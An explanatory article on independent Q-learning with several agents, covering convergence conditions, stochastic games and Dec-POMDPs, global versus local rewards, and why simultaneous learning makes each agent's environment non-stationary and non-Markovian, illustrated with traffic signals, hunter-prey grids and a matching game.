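# Independent Q-learning with several agents: non-stationary environments, shared global rewards and the cost of computing them centrally

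## Q-learning, stochastic games and kinds of reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Independent Q-learning is a method for training several agents that act in the same environment at once. Each agent runs Q-learning, an algorithm designed for a single agent, and treats the others as part of its environment. One difficulty is that this environment changes as the other agents learn. Another is that, if all the agents are to serve a common goal, something has to measure how the whole system is doing and send them the result.

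Traffic signals are a convenient example. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) simulated a three-by-three grid of intersections with block lengths from central Athens. They modeled each intersection as an agent that learns when to change its lights. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization, which adjusts a policy directly, rather than Q-learning, but the problem they describe also arises with Q-learning.

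### One signal learning alone

Suppose at first that only one of the nine signals learns, while the other eight run on fixed timers.

The state is the situation in which the agent chooses an action. In the Athens grid, a signal receives 79 numbers at each step. Most describe the approaching traffic, including the speed and distance of the nearest vehicles and the share of vehicles standing in a queue. The rest give the current phase of the signal and of its four neighbors, and the time since each last changed. An action is a choice among eight phases, each a set of green lights whose traffic streams do not cross. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Pei and colleagues define it as the mean speed on the roads leading into the intersection minus the length of the queue there, both normalized and weighted. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for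 each action, in every state.

A signal that maximized only the next reward would do badly, because each change of phase triggers five seconds of yellow and red, during which the stopped vehicles lower the reward, and the benefit comes afterwards. The agent therefore maximizes a sum of future rewards in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

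Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent has seen a reward r and a new state s', and it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

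The maximum runs over all actions a' available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s',a') is a new estimate of the action's value, based partly on the reward the agent received. The bracketed term is the difference between this estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

Suppose a traffic signal has a queue on its north-south road, and its Q-table holds 1.0 for giving that road a green light. After the signal turns that light green, the normalized speed on the incoming roads is 0.5 and the normalized queue is 0.3. With both weights set to 1, the reward is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The largest of the eight entries for the new state is 2.0, so with γ = 0.9 the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.0. This is 1.0 above the old entry, so with α = 0.1 the entry rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The update changes no other entry and requires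 no model of how traffic flows.

Once the table is right, the best policy is simply to take the action with the largest entry. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table does become right, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment is stationary and has the Markov property. The expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and this dependence never changes. Rewards also stay within some bound.
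- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state-action pair, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent stores its values in a look-up table.

A rate of 1/(k+1) on the k-th visit satisfies the condition on learning rates. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise in single rewards die out. A constant rate, such as the 0.1 above, has an infinite sum of squares, so the entries keep fluctuating. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the condition also requires endless visits to each pair, because the sum for a pair runs only over the steps at which the agent visits it, and a finite number of visits cannot give an infinite sum.

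The proof relies on a fixed environment at one step. Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience written on a card, with its state, action, reward and next state. They define an artificial game that replays these cards, with the learning rates determining how likely each card is to come up, and show that the entries in the Q-table are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, its average rewards and transition frequencies approach those of the real environment, so the Q-values approach the real optimal values. This last step requires the real environment's average rewards and transition frequencies to stay fixed. If the traffic had followed one pattern in the early cards and another in the late ones, the deck would describe a mixture of the two.

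The guarantee also holds only in the limit, as every table entry is visited again and again, and tables grow quickly. If a signal recorded only whether the queue in each of eight traffic movements was short, medium or long, it would have 3⁸ = 6,561 states and, with eight phases, 52,488 table entries. A table is infeasible with seventy-nine measurements, many of them on continuous scales, so large systems use neural networks to estimate the values instead. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are not stored in a table.

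### Nine signals at once

When all nine signals learn, what happens at one intersection depends on the others, since a green light at one corner sends a group of cars to the next. The standard model for this is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. All agents act simultaneously, and the next state and the rewards depend on their joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. Nine signals with eight phases each have 8⁹, or about 134 million, joint actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the name Markov game for the usual case in which the next state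 depends only on the present state and joint action, though many authors use the two names interchangeably.

With several reward functions, "the best policy" has no obvious meaning, because what is best for one signal depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that the players may choose their strategies at random. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. For example, two neighboring signals can be in equilibrium when both favor the side streets, even if both would do better by favoring the avenue together. Neither gains by switching alone, because its cars would only run into the other's red light.

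Shapley proved that such equilibria exist in two-player stochastic games with directly opposed rewards. Fink later extended the result to any number of players and any rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

The stochastic game still assumes that every agent sees the full state. For traffic that would mean the position and travel time of every vehicle in the network, together with the phase of every signal, as *SocialLight* (2023), a paper on distributed signal control, defines it. A real signal knows roughly what the detectors under its own approach roads register. The model for agents that see only a part and pursue one common goal is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it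 by the following items:

- a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent (the nine signals, the traffic conditions, the eight phases);
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state under a joint action;
- a single reward function R(s,a), which assigns one number to a state and a joint action;
- a set of possible observations for each agent, and a function O that gives their probabilities;
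- a horizon, meaning the number of steps, and a discount factor.

A solution is a set of local policies, each of which maps one agent's observations and actions so far to its next action. The history matters because the agent doesn't see the full state. For example, a traffic signal that recorded cars leaving the previous corner twenty seconds ago can predict their arrival, even if its own detectors haven't detected them yet. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. The signals of Pei and colleagues use only the latest observation, but it includes the time since each neighbor last changed phase, which replaces some of the missing history.

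Partial observability makes the problem far harder. With a finite horizon, a fully observed single-agent problem can be solved exactly in time polynomial in its size, while solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The definition does not mention any unit that observes the full state and the joint action, evaluates R from them and passes the result on. This matters a good deal in practice, because no agent observes either input. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, the environment yields the reward at each step, along with the agents' observations. That is accurate for a simulator, which holds the whole state in memory and can compute R in a line of code. For a street grid, someone has to build equipment to produce the reward.

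The omission did not matter in planning, the field where the model was developed. A planning algorithm works out the policies in advance from a known model of the environment and uses only the expected reward. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) even assumes that the agents do not observe their immediate rewards, since a reward could reveal something about the state that their observations leave out. A learner has no such model, so it needs the actual reward r at every update.

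### Global and local rewards

A global reward is a single number that scores the whole system and is the same for every agent. A local reward is one that an agent can compute from its own measurements. Pei and colleagues use both. Each traffic signal has a local reward based on the speeds and queues on its incoming roads, and the reward used in training is the sum of all nine local rewards. If eight signals have local rewards of 0.4 and the ninth, which has a jam, has −0.5, all nine receive a global reward of 2.7, including the jammed one.

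*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning on Traffic Signal Control* (2022) uses a different reward, the negative of the total waiting time of all vehicles at all intersections, divided by the number of intersections. According to *SocialLight*, traffic engineers aim to reduce the total trip time of all vehicles. No single intersection can measure this, because trips begin and end elsewhere. Designers therefore often use local quantities such as queue length or waiting time, on the grounds that these "align well enough" with trip time. The alignment is imperfect because a signal can shorten its own queue by releasing cars into a street that is already full, which raises its local reward while making traffic worse across the network.

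Some rewards fit neither definition. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem* (2021), a signal's reward is minus the average number of vehicles waiting at its own intersection and the adjacent ones, so it needs messages only from its neighbors. *Intelligent Coordination among Multiple Traffic Intersections Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) averages the rewards of four intersections, combines that average with each intersection's own reward at equal weight, and keeps only the sign of the result. The signals may receive different rewards, but each needs data from the other three to compute its own. How much communication a reward requires therefore depends on where its inputs come from, not on whether all agents receive the same value. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that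 in large systems, collecting those inputs from every component at every step can take more resources than relying on local information.

### Who knows what during training

Researchers sort multi-agent methods by where information is available while the agents learn and act. Amato separates the agent, which picks actions, from the learning algorithm, which uses rewards to improve the agent's policy. These distinctions give three standard arrangements for cooperative problems.

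| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm receives during training | What each agent's action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Central training and execution | Histories, actions and observations of all agents, and the joint reward | The choice of a central controller that sees all histories |
| Central training with decentralized execution | Histories, actions and observations of all agents, the joint reward, and sometimes the full state | Its own history |
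| Decentralized training and execution | For each agent separately: its own history, action and observation, and the joint reward | Its own history |

The Athens grid belongs in the middle row. During training, a central program pools the experience of all nine signals to update one shared policy. After training, each signal applies that policy to its own observation. Independent Q-learning belongs in the bottom row.

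The joint reward appears in all three rows. Where training is central, it requires little extra data, because the algorithm already holds data from every agent and can often compute the reward from them. In the bottom row, it is the only item that a signal could not get from its own detectors. Signals need the reward only while they are learning, because a policy does not take rewards as input. Signals that keep learning in the street need a new value of it for every update.

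## The independent Q-learning algorithm and its assumptions

Independent Q-learning gives each of n agents its own Q-table and runs Watkins's algorithm on all the tables at once. At every step, each agent i does the following:

1. It makes an observation oᵢ. For a traffic signal, this might be the queues on its own approach roads.
2. It chooses an action aᵢ. Usually this is the action with the largest entry for oᵢ, but sometimes the agent tries another one.
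3. It acts at the same moment as all the other agents. Their joint action determines the next state and the rewards.
4. It receives a reward rᵢ and makes a new observation oᵢ'.
5. It corrects one entry in its own table:

Qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(oᵢ',a') − Qᵢ(oᵢ,aᵢ)]

This is the single-agent update with a subscript added for the agent. The other agents influence both rᵢ and oᵢ', but the formula has no term for them, and agent i never sees their actions, observations, rewards or Q-tables. If the queue at one traffic signal shrinks because a neighboring signal held cars back, the update still raises the value of the action the first signal just took.

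Two rules are common for the choice in step 2. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Under Boltzmann exploration, it takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is called the temperature. If two actions have values of 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one about 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 55% of the time at T = 5. Designers usually lower ε or T as training goes on. With several learners, each agent's random actions also affect what the others experience.

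### How large the tables grow

The main attraction of the method is the size of its tables. If all agents see the same |S| states and each has |A| actions, independent learning needs n tables of |S||A| entries. A central learner that stores a value for every joint action needs one table of |S||A|ⁿ entries. With 100 states and four actions, the totals are:

| Agents | Entries in all independent tables | Entries in one joint table |
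|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 102,400 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 104,857,600 |

Learning time is a bigger problem than memory, because Q-learning has to visit every entry many times. Each step of the environment updates one entry in every agent's independent table, but only one entry in the whole joint table. If ten agents spread their visits evenly, each independent learner returns to a given entry about once every 400 steps, and a joint learner about once every 105 million steps.

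The comparison holds the number of states fixed, which favors independent learning. If the state includes the position of every agent, the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does the size of each independent table. Independent tables stay small only if each agent observes a limited part of the system.

Independent learners' smaller tables do not necessarily make them behave worse. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and central Q-learning in a predator-prey chase on an eight-by-eight grid. Both kinds of learner saw the full state. The independent learners stored values for their own moves, while the central learner stored values for joint moves and used the sum of its team's rewards. The researchers trained every pairing for 40,000 rounds with ten random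 seeds. When predators and prey moved at the same speed, the chases were shortest if both sides learned independently. Across three speed settings, central learning had no consistent advantage.

Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from this. First, a short chase is a success for the predators but a failure for the prey, and independent predators needed much longer to catch centrally trained prey. Second, the central learner had to let its agents act separately, so Atif and colleagues averaged its joint values over the other agents' possible actions, and each agent took the move with the highest average. This loses much of a joint table's ability to pick moves that work well together.

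### Tan's hunters and prey

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of the method, Tan (1993) used independent agents as a benchmark. He asked whether agents that cooperate during training outperform the same number of independent agents, and how much communication the cooperation requires. He placed hunters and randomly moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid, where each agent could move up, down, left or right. A hunter observed only the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited field of view, or received a default signal if it saw none. It chose its moves by Boltzmann exploration and updated its table of action values by Q-learning.

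Each hunter received its own reward, which was positive when it took part in a capture and slightly negative for every other move. A capture happened in the hunter's own cell or, in the tasks that needed two hunters, at most one cell away, so no central unit had to count the captures on the whole grid or send the hunters a total.

Independent hunters learned to catch prey in far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random. Tan then let them cooperate in several ways.

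In the first experiments, hunters shared sensations. Each told the other where it had moved and what prey it saw, and a hunter with no prey in sight used its partner's report. The benefit depended on how far the hunters could see. Sharing shortened the hunt both during and after training with the longest of three sight ranges, but with the shortest it lengthened the hunt during training and made no difference afterwards. Reports from short-sighted hunters were of little use because these hunters could not keep a prey in view long enough for their partners to learn to catch up.

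Sharing what the hunters had learned was more reliable. Two hunters could use a single policy, average their separate policies at intervals, or send each other the full record of a successful hunt, which the recipient replayed to update its own table. All three methods sped up learning, but independent hunters eventually performed just as well. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any method was better than the others. Records from an expert hunter, which always took the shortest path to its prey, helped more than any of these methods.

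He also worked out upper bounds on the communication. Suppose two hunters can each see four cells in every direction. A sensation then has 82 possible values (81 relative positions and "no prey"), which fit into 7 bits. An action takes 2 bits, and a reward with two possible values takes 1. If a stored Q-value takes 16 bits and the hunters average their policies every ten steps, his bounds give the following amounts:

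| What the hunters share | Upper bound per hunter and step | Bits in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensations | One sensation and one action | 9 |
| A single policy | One sensation, one action and one reward | 10 |
| Records of successful hunts | (N − 1) × E | 10 |
| Averaged policies | (N − 1) × P × F | 820 |

Here N is the number of hunters, E is the size of one sensation, action and reward, P is the size of a complete policy, and F is how often the hunters exchange policies. Averaging requires a lot of communication because each exchange transmits the whole table. The single policy requires little communication, but one hunter has to act as the center. It keeps the table, receives sensations and rewards from the other hunter, and sends back actions.

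The advantage of sharing a policy may also depend on the task. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov tested policy sharing on a larger grid, where agents pursued rewards that appeared in random places and expired. Agents with a common policy did much better than independent agents when each agent had its own copy of the world, but much worse when they all shared one. The researchers attribute the worse result to a loss of diversity, since agents with the same policy have the same preferences and compete for the same rewards.

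Independent hunters failed most clearly in the tasks where each capture required two hunters. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to run straight at the nearest one. If both chose the same prey, they caught it; otherwise they were penalized. Their performance kept fluctuating over thousands of trials. Tan then added the partner's relative position to each hunter's observation. This made the tables much larger and slowed early learning, but these hunters soon overtook the independent ones and eventually needed fewer steps. Hunters that also shared their sensations learned even more slowly at first but performed best in the end.

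Even with only one prey, which both hunters can simply run toward, independent hunters were slower than hunters that could see their partner. Tan suspected that these hunters had learned to herd the prey, although their movements were hard to analyze.

### Independent learners and joint-action learners

The hunters that saw their partner were not independent in Tan's sense, but they still stored values only for their own moves. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) later distinguishes what an agent observes about the others from what it learns values for. It defines an independent learner as an agent that learns Q-values for its individual actions, using experiences that each pair its own action with the reward. A joint-action learner learns Q-values for joint actions from pairs of a joint action and the reward, so it must be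 able to see what every other agent did.

The setting is a repeated game with no changing state, in which all agents receive the same reward. With two agents and two actions each, an independent learner stores two values and a joint-action learner stores four. Each joint-action learner keeps its own full joint table, so together they store more than a single central learner would.

A joint-action learner controls only its own part of the joint action, so it can't simply choose the largest entry in its Q-table. Instead, it counts how often each other agent has taken each action and treats these frequencies as probabilities. It then values each of its own actions as the average of the joint values, weighted by these probabilities.

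Suppose two neighboring traffic signals receive a reward of 3 if both favor the avenue, 2 if both favor the side streets, and 0 if they differ. The second signal has favored the side streets in seven of the last ten rounds. A joint-action learner at the first signal values the avenue at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the side streets at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. An independent learner that has tried both actions often enough arrives at about the same values, because they are the average rewards it has received for each action. This is why Claus and Boutilier found only a modest difference between the two learners in a simple coordination game.

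The two learners differ when the neighbor's behavior changes. If the second signal switches to the avenue permanently, the four joint values remain correct and the joint-action learner only has to revise its frequencies. The independent learner has to relearn both of its values from new rewards.

Claus and Boutilier consider independent learning appropriate if an agent is unaware of the others, cannot identify their actions, or has no reason to think they act strategically. An agent that has such information may also ignore it. A learner needs a reward for every update, whether or not it takes the others' actions into account.

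### Two networks playing Pong

A deep Q-network estimates the values with a neural network instead of a table, so it can handle observations as large as a video game screen. As Amato describes it, training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target r + γ max Q(s',a'). To keep learning stable, the algorithm computes the target with a separate copy of the network and trains on examples drawn from a store of past experience.

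In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had two such networks play the video game Pong against each other. Each network controlled one paddle, took the whole screen as input and received its own reward. It could move its paddle up or down, hold it still, or launch the ball. The networks trained for 12.5 million steps, and the share of random moves fell from 100% to 5% during the first million.

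Only the rewards differed between versions of the game. In the competitive version, the player that scored received +1 and the player that missed the ball received −1. In the cooperative version, both received −1 whenever the ball went out of play. In intermediate versions, the reward for scoring lay between −1 and +1.

Competitive players learned to return the ball and to serve quickly. Cooperative players learned to keep the ball in play for a long time, mostly by passing it horizontally without touching the walls. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth. This reduced the harm from exploration, because a random move can push a paddle at the edge in only one direction. Cooperative players also learned to delay serving, because they could receive only penalties once the ball was in play, and waiting postponed them.

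These results show that two independent networks can learn to cooperate from a shared penalty, but not how well other methods would have done. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) compares methods in competitive Pong. DRON, which models its opponent, came first in head-to-head matches, with independent deep Q-networks close behind. Pong favors independent learners because both players see everything relevant on the screen. The independent learners also shared network parameters and trained on both sides of the screen, which may have helped them.

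### What the algorithm assumes

An agent can satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions on exploration, learning rates and table storage by itself, at least in a small problem, but four other assumptions depend on the rest of the system.

The first assumption is that the environment is stationary. This fails while the other agents are learning, because changes in their policies also change the expected reward for the same action in the same state. Claus and Boutilier note that Q-learning then loses its guarantee of convergence, although it can still succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

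The Markov property generally fails too, because the other agents' next actions depend on what they have learned from earlier events, which the current state does not record. The property holds if the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state and the learner observes that state.

Whether an agent's observations are sufficient depends on the task and the design. They are sufficient in Pong, but Tan's independent hunters could not tell whether a partner was close enough to help. An agent can fill some of the gaps from its history, and Amato gives a form of Q-learning that stores a value Q(h,a) for each history h instead of each state. But the number of histories grows quickly. A hunter with 82 possible sensations and four actions has 328 possible combinations of action and sensation after one step and 107,584 after two. The other agents' behavior also still changes,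 even if an agent remembers all of its own experience.

Finally, the algorithm assumes that each agent receives a reward at every step. In Pong, the game software supplied it, although Tampuu and colleagues had to modify the code to return rewards for two players. Tan's hunters did not need an external source because each was present at the captures that earned it a reward. If Tan had rewarded every hunter for every capture on the grid, the hunters would have needed reports of captures outside their field of view, and his communication bounds would have needed another term for these reports.

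## Why simultaneous learning makes each agent's environment non-stationary

An independent learner's environment changes during training because the other agents change how they behave. The rules of the stochastic game stay the same, so a given joint action in a given state leads to each next state with the same probability throughout training.

### The local decision process

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. At the same moment, the other agents take a combination of actions a₋ᵢ, where −i stands for every agent except i. They choose separately, so the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities that the agents' policies give to their parts of it:

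π₋ᵢ,ₜ(a₋ᵢ|s) = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ,ₜ(aⱼ|s)

The subscript t marks the time, since policies change during learning. For any one combination, the game's transition function T gives the probability of the next state s'. Agent i does not know which combination the others chose, so it faces the average of T over all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

Tᵢ,ₜ(s'|s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ,ₜ(a₋ᵢ|s) T(s'|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions. The agent's expected reward is the same kind of average:

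Rᵢ,ₜ(s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ,ₜ(a₋ᵢ|s) Rᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ)

These two formulas define agent i's local decision process, which is the environment as that agent experiences it, including the other agents' current behavior. The game's functions, T and Rᵢ, are fixed, and only the weights depend on time. As Murphy notes, an agent's local transition probabilities can therefore change even though the underlying environment is stationary.

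For example, suppose a traffic signal gives the avenue a green light. The probability of a long queue is 0.8 if the next signal upstream does the same, and 0.1 if it holds its cars back. While the upstream signal favors the avenue half the time, the local probability of a long queue is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Once that signal has learned to favor the avenue 90% of the time, the same action leads to a long queue with probability 0.73, even though the roads and traffic rules haven't changed.

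The agent never calculates these sums, which would have 8⁸, or about 17 million, terms for one of nine signals with eight phases each. Each step gives the agent one sample from the local process as it is at that moment.

If the agent receives only an observation instead of the full state, the average also covers all the states that could produce that observation. How often each state occurs depends on every agent's policy, including the agent's own, so the local process can change in more ways.

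The formulas also limit how much the agent's environment can change. If one partner shifts 0.3 of its probability from some actions to others, no local transition probability changes by more than 0.3, and the expected immediate reward changes by at most 0.3 times the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Small shifts by many partners can add up. If eight neighbors each go from always choosing one action to choosing it 95% of the time, the probability that they all choose it drops from 1 to 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

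### A matching game

The simplest game that Claus and Boutilier studied shows how simultaneous learning affects each agent. Two agents, A and B, each choose left or right. Both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. The game has no changing state, so A's local decision process consists of two expected rewards. If B chooses left with probability q, left is worth 10q to A and right is worth 10(1 − q). When B is equally likely to choose either, both choices are worth 5 to A.

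At q = 0.6, left is worth 6 and right is worth 4, so A should choose left. If q falls to 0.3, left is worth 3 and right is worth 7, so A should choose right. If A always chose left, its average reward would halve, although neither its policy nor the game had changed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe non-stationarity as a change in an agent's expected return caused only by the other agents' updates. A therefore has no single optimal policy. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, write the optimal policy as a best response, which is a function of the others' policies.

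A's table takes time to follow the change. With no next state, the Q-learning update reduces to Q ← Q + α(r − Q). At a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the gap on average. If the entries start at their old correct values of 6 and 4, and B then stays at q = 0.3, their averages after n updates each are 3 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ for left and 7 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ for right:

| Updates of each entry since the change | Average entry for left | Average entry for right |
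|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 4.97 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 5.95 |
| 20 | 3.36 | 6.64 |
| 30 | 3.13 | 6.87 |

Right overtakes left at the fourth update, but each entry needs 22 updates to cover 90% of the distance to its new value.

The table assumes that A tries both actions equally often, but a learner that exploits what it knows does not. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, A chooses right in only 5% of rounds as long as left has the larger entry. The entry for right therefore barely changes, and A switches after about ten rounds, mostly because the entry for left has fallen to about 4. A then rarely chooses left, so that entry stays too high for a long time.

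A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but add noise. Every reward is either 10 or 0, so even if q stays at 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the entries fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The true values of the two actions are only 2 apart. A rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.35, but each entry then needs about 230 updates to move 90% of the way to a new true value.

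Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof uses decreasing learning rates, which let Q-learning settle on the right values in a fixed environment but make it even slower to adapt when the environment changes. With a rate of 1/(k+1) on the k-th visit, each entry is roughly the average of all the rewards the agent has received for that action. If the reward averages 6 over the first 1,000 visits and then drops to an average of 3, the entry takes another 1,000 visits to fall to 4.5.

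So far B has kept its new policy fixed. In practice B is also learning, and the value of each action to B depends on how often A chooses the same action. When A chooses right more often, right becomes more valuable to B, and B's response changes the values of A's actions again.

The exploration rule affects how abruptly this happens. With ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent chooses its preferred action 95% of the time, even if the two actions' values are nearly equal. If B's two entries are almost equal, a single update can reverse their order, and B's probability of choosing left falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The values of A's actions then change from 9.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 9.5 in one round. Under Boltzmann exploration, a small change in B's entries changes its policy only slightly.

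Learning can still succeed. Claus and Boutilier's independent learners used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature, and in this game they learned to match each other within a few dozen rounds.

A single Q-learner's target, r + γ max Q(s',a'), also moves because it includes the learner's own changing estimates. In a fixed environment, however, those estimates approach fixed optimal values. In the matching game, the target includes no estimates of future rewards, but the correct values themselves change. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that an agent can still learn in some non-stationary environments. Learning becomes impossible only if the environment changes so chaotically that past experience is irrelevant to current actions.

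### Drift and dependence on history

Q-learning assumes both that the environment is stationary and that it has the Markov property, and either assumption can fail without the other. Four versions of B in the matching game show the difference:

| How B chooses | Does B's rule change over time? | Does earlier history help to predict B's next choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 0.6 in every round | No | No |
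| Left with probability 0.6 for 1,000 rounds, then 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Copies A's previous choice | No | Yes |
| Learns by Q-learning | Yes | Yes |

When B switches after 1,000 rounds, A's environment is non-stationary but still Markovian, because the probability of left in any given round doesn't depend on what happened before. If A knew the round number, remembering earlier rounds would not help it further.

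When B copies A's previous choice, its rule never changes. It behaves like tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify as stationary because it does not depend on time. Yet when A chooses left, it receives 10 if its previous choice was also left and 0 if it was right. If A's state does not include its previous choice, the same action can produce different rewards that the state does not explain. Adding that choice to the state restores the Markov property.

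Researchers often treat stationarity and the Markov property as one condition. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues write of the Markov property as "denoting a stationary environment", and *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* treats the loss of the Markov property as a direct result of changing transition probabilities. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different remedies. An agent can cope with slow drift by giving more weight to recent experience, but this does not help against a partner that copies the agent's last move. The agent needs memory to deal with such a partner, though memory does not help with a change on a fixed date.

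Dependence on history can harm Q-learning even without drift. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) analyzes a learner in an environment whose statistics are constant over time but whose next observation depends on the whole past. If the learner treats its limited state as Markovian, its update contains an extra offset term from the history that the state leaves out.

### How a partner's learning makes history matter

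With a partner that learns, the two problems come together. Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, gave formal conditions under which an independent learner's environment loses the Markov property. The idea is that an agent's past action can influence what its partner learned, and therefore what the partner does now. Their result combines three conditions:

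- **Divergent learning paths.** Two different histories lead to the same present state but leave the partner with different policies.
- **Attainability.** Both histories can actually occur while the agents are learning.
- **Observable effects.** The difference in the partner's behavior changes what the agent experiences next.

If all three hold, the same state and action have different consequences depending on the history.

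The matching game satisfies these conditions after one round. A's state records only whether the two agents matched in the previous round. B keeps one entry for left and one for right, both starting at 0, and uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

If both agents choose left in the first round, B receives 10, its entry for left rises to 1, and it will choose left in the next round with probability 0.95. If both choose right instead, B's entry for right rises to 1, and it will choose left in the next round with probability 0.05. A's state is the same in both cases because the agents matched. But if A chooses left in the second round, the probability that they match again is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

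The two learning paths diverge because B ends up with a different policy in each. Both histories can occur, each with probability 1/4, when the agents begin by choosing at random. B's behavior has an observable effect because it determines whether the next state is a match.

Remembering its last choice would help A, but not for long. Suppose the agents matched on right in the second round. If they also matched on right in the first round, B's entries are now 0 for left and 1.9 for right, and B will choose left with probability 0.05. If they matched on left in the first round, both of B's entries are 1, and B will choose left with probability 0.5. A remembers the same last round in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. To predict B exactly, A would need to know B's learning rule and remember every round. A round can go four ways from A's point of view (two choices, each with a match or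 a miss), so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds.

The theorem establishes that the dependence exists, but the dependence can be small. In the example it is extreme because B has learned almost nothing yet and follows its larger entry 95% of the time. If both of B's entries were instead 5 and it used Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 5, a match on left would raise its probability of choosing left from 0.5 to about 0.525, and a match on right would lower it to about 0.475. The Markov property would still fail, but A would make only a small error by ignoring history.

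Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, analysed how small changes in the environment affect Q-learning. An ε-MDP is an environment whose transition probabilities may change over time but must stay within a small distance ε of a fixed set. (This ε is not the exploration rate.) They proved that an algorithm that converges to the optimal values in a fixed environment ends up at most a distance proportional to ε from them in the changing one. *Searching for Plannable Domains can Speed up Reinforcement Learning*, which applies the same theory, notes that the changes may even be non-Markovian.

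The guarantee is therefore useful if the partners' policies vary only a little around some fixed policy. It is of little use early in training, when agents move from random choices to strong preferences, or with ε-greedy partners that keep reversing their choices.

### When the problem disappears

If the partners follow fixed policies based on the current state, even random ones, the weights in the two formulas are constant. Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee then applies again to a learner that sees the full state and meets the other conditions.

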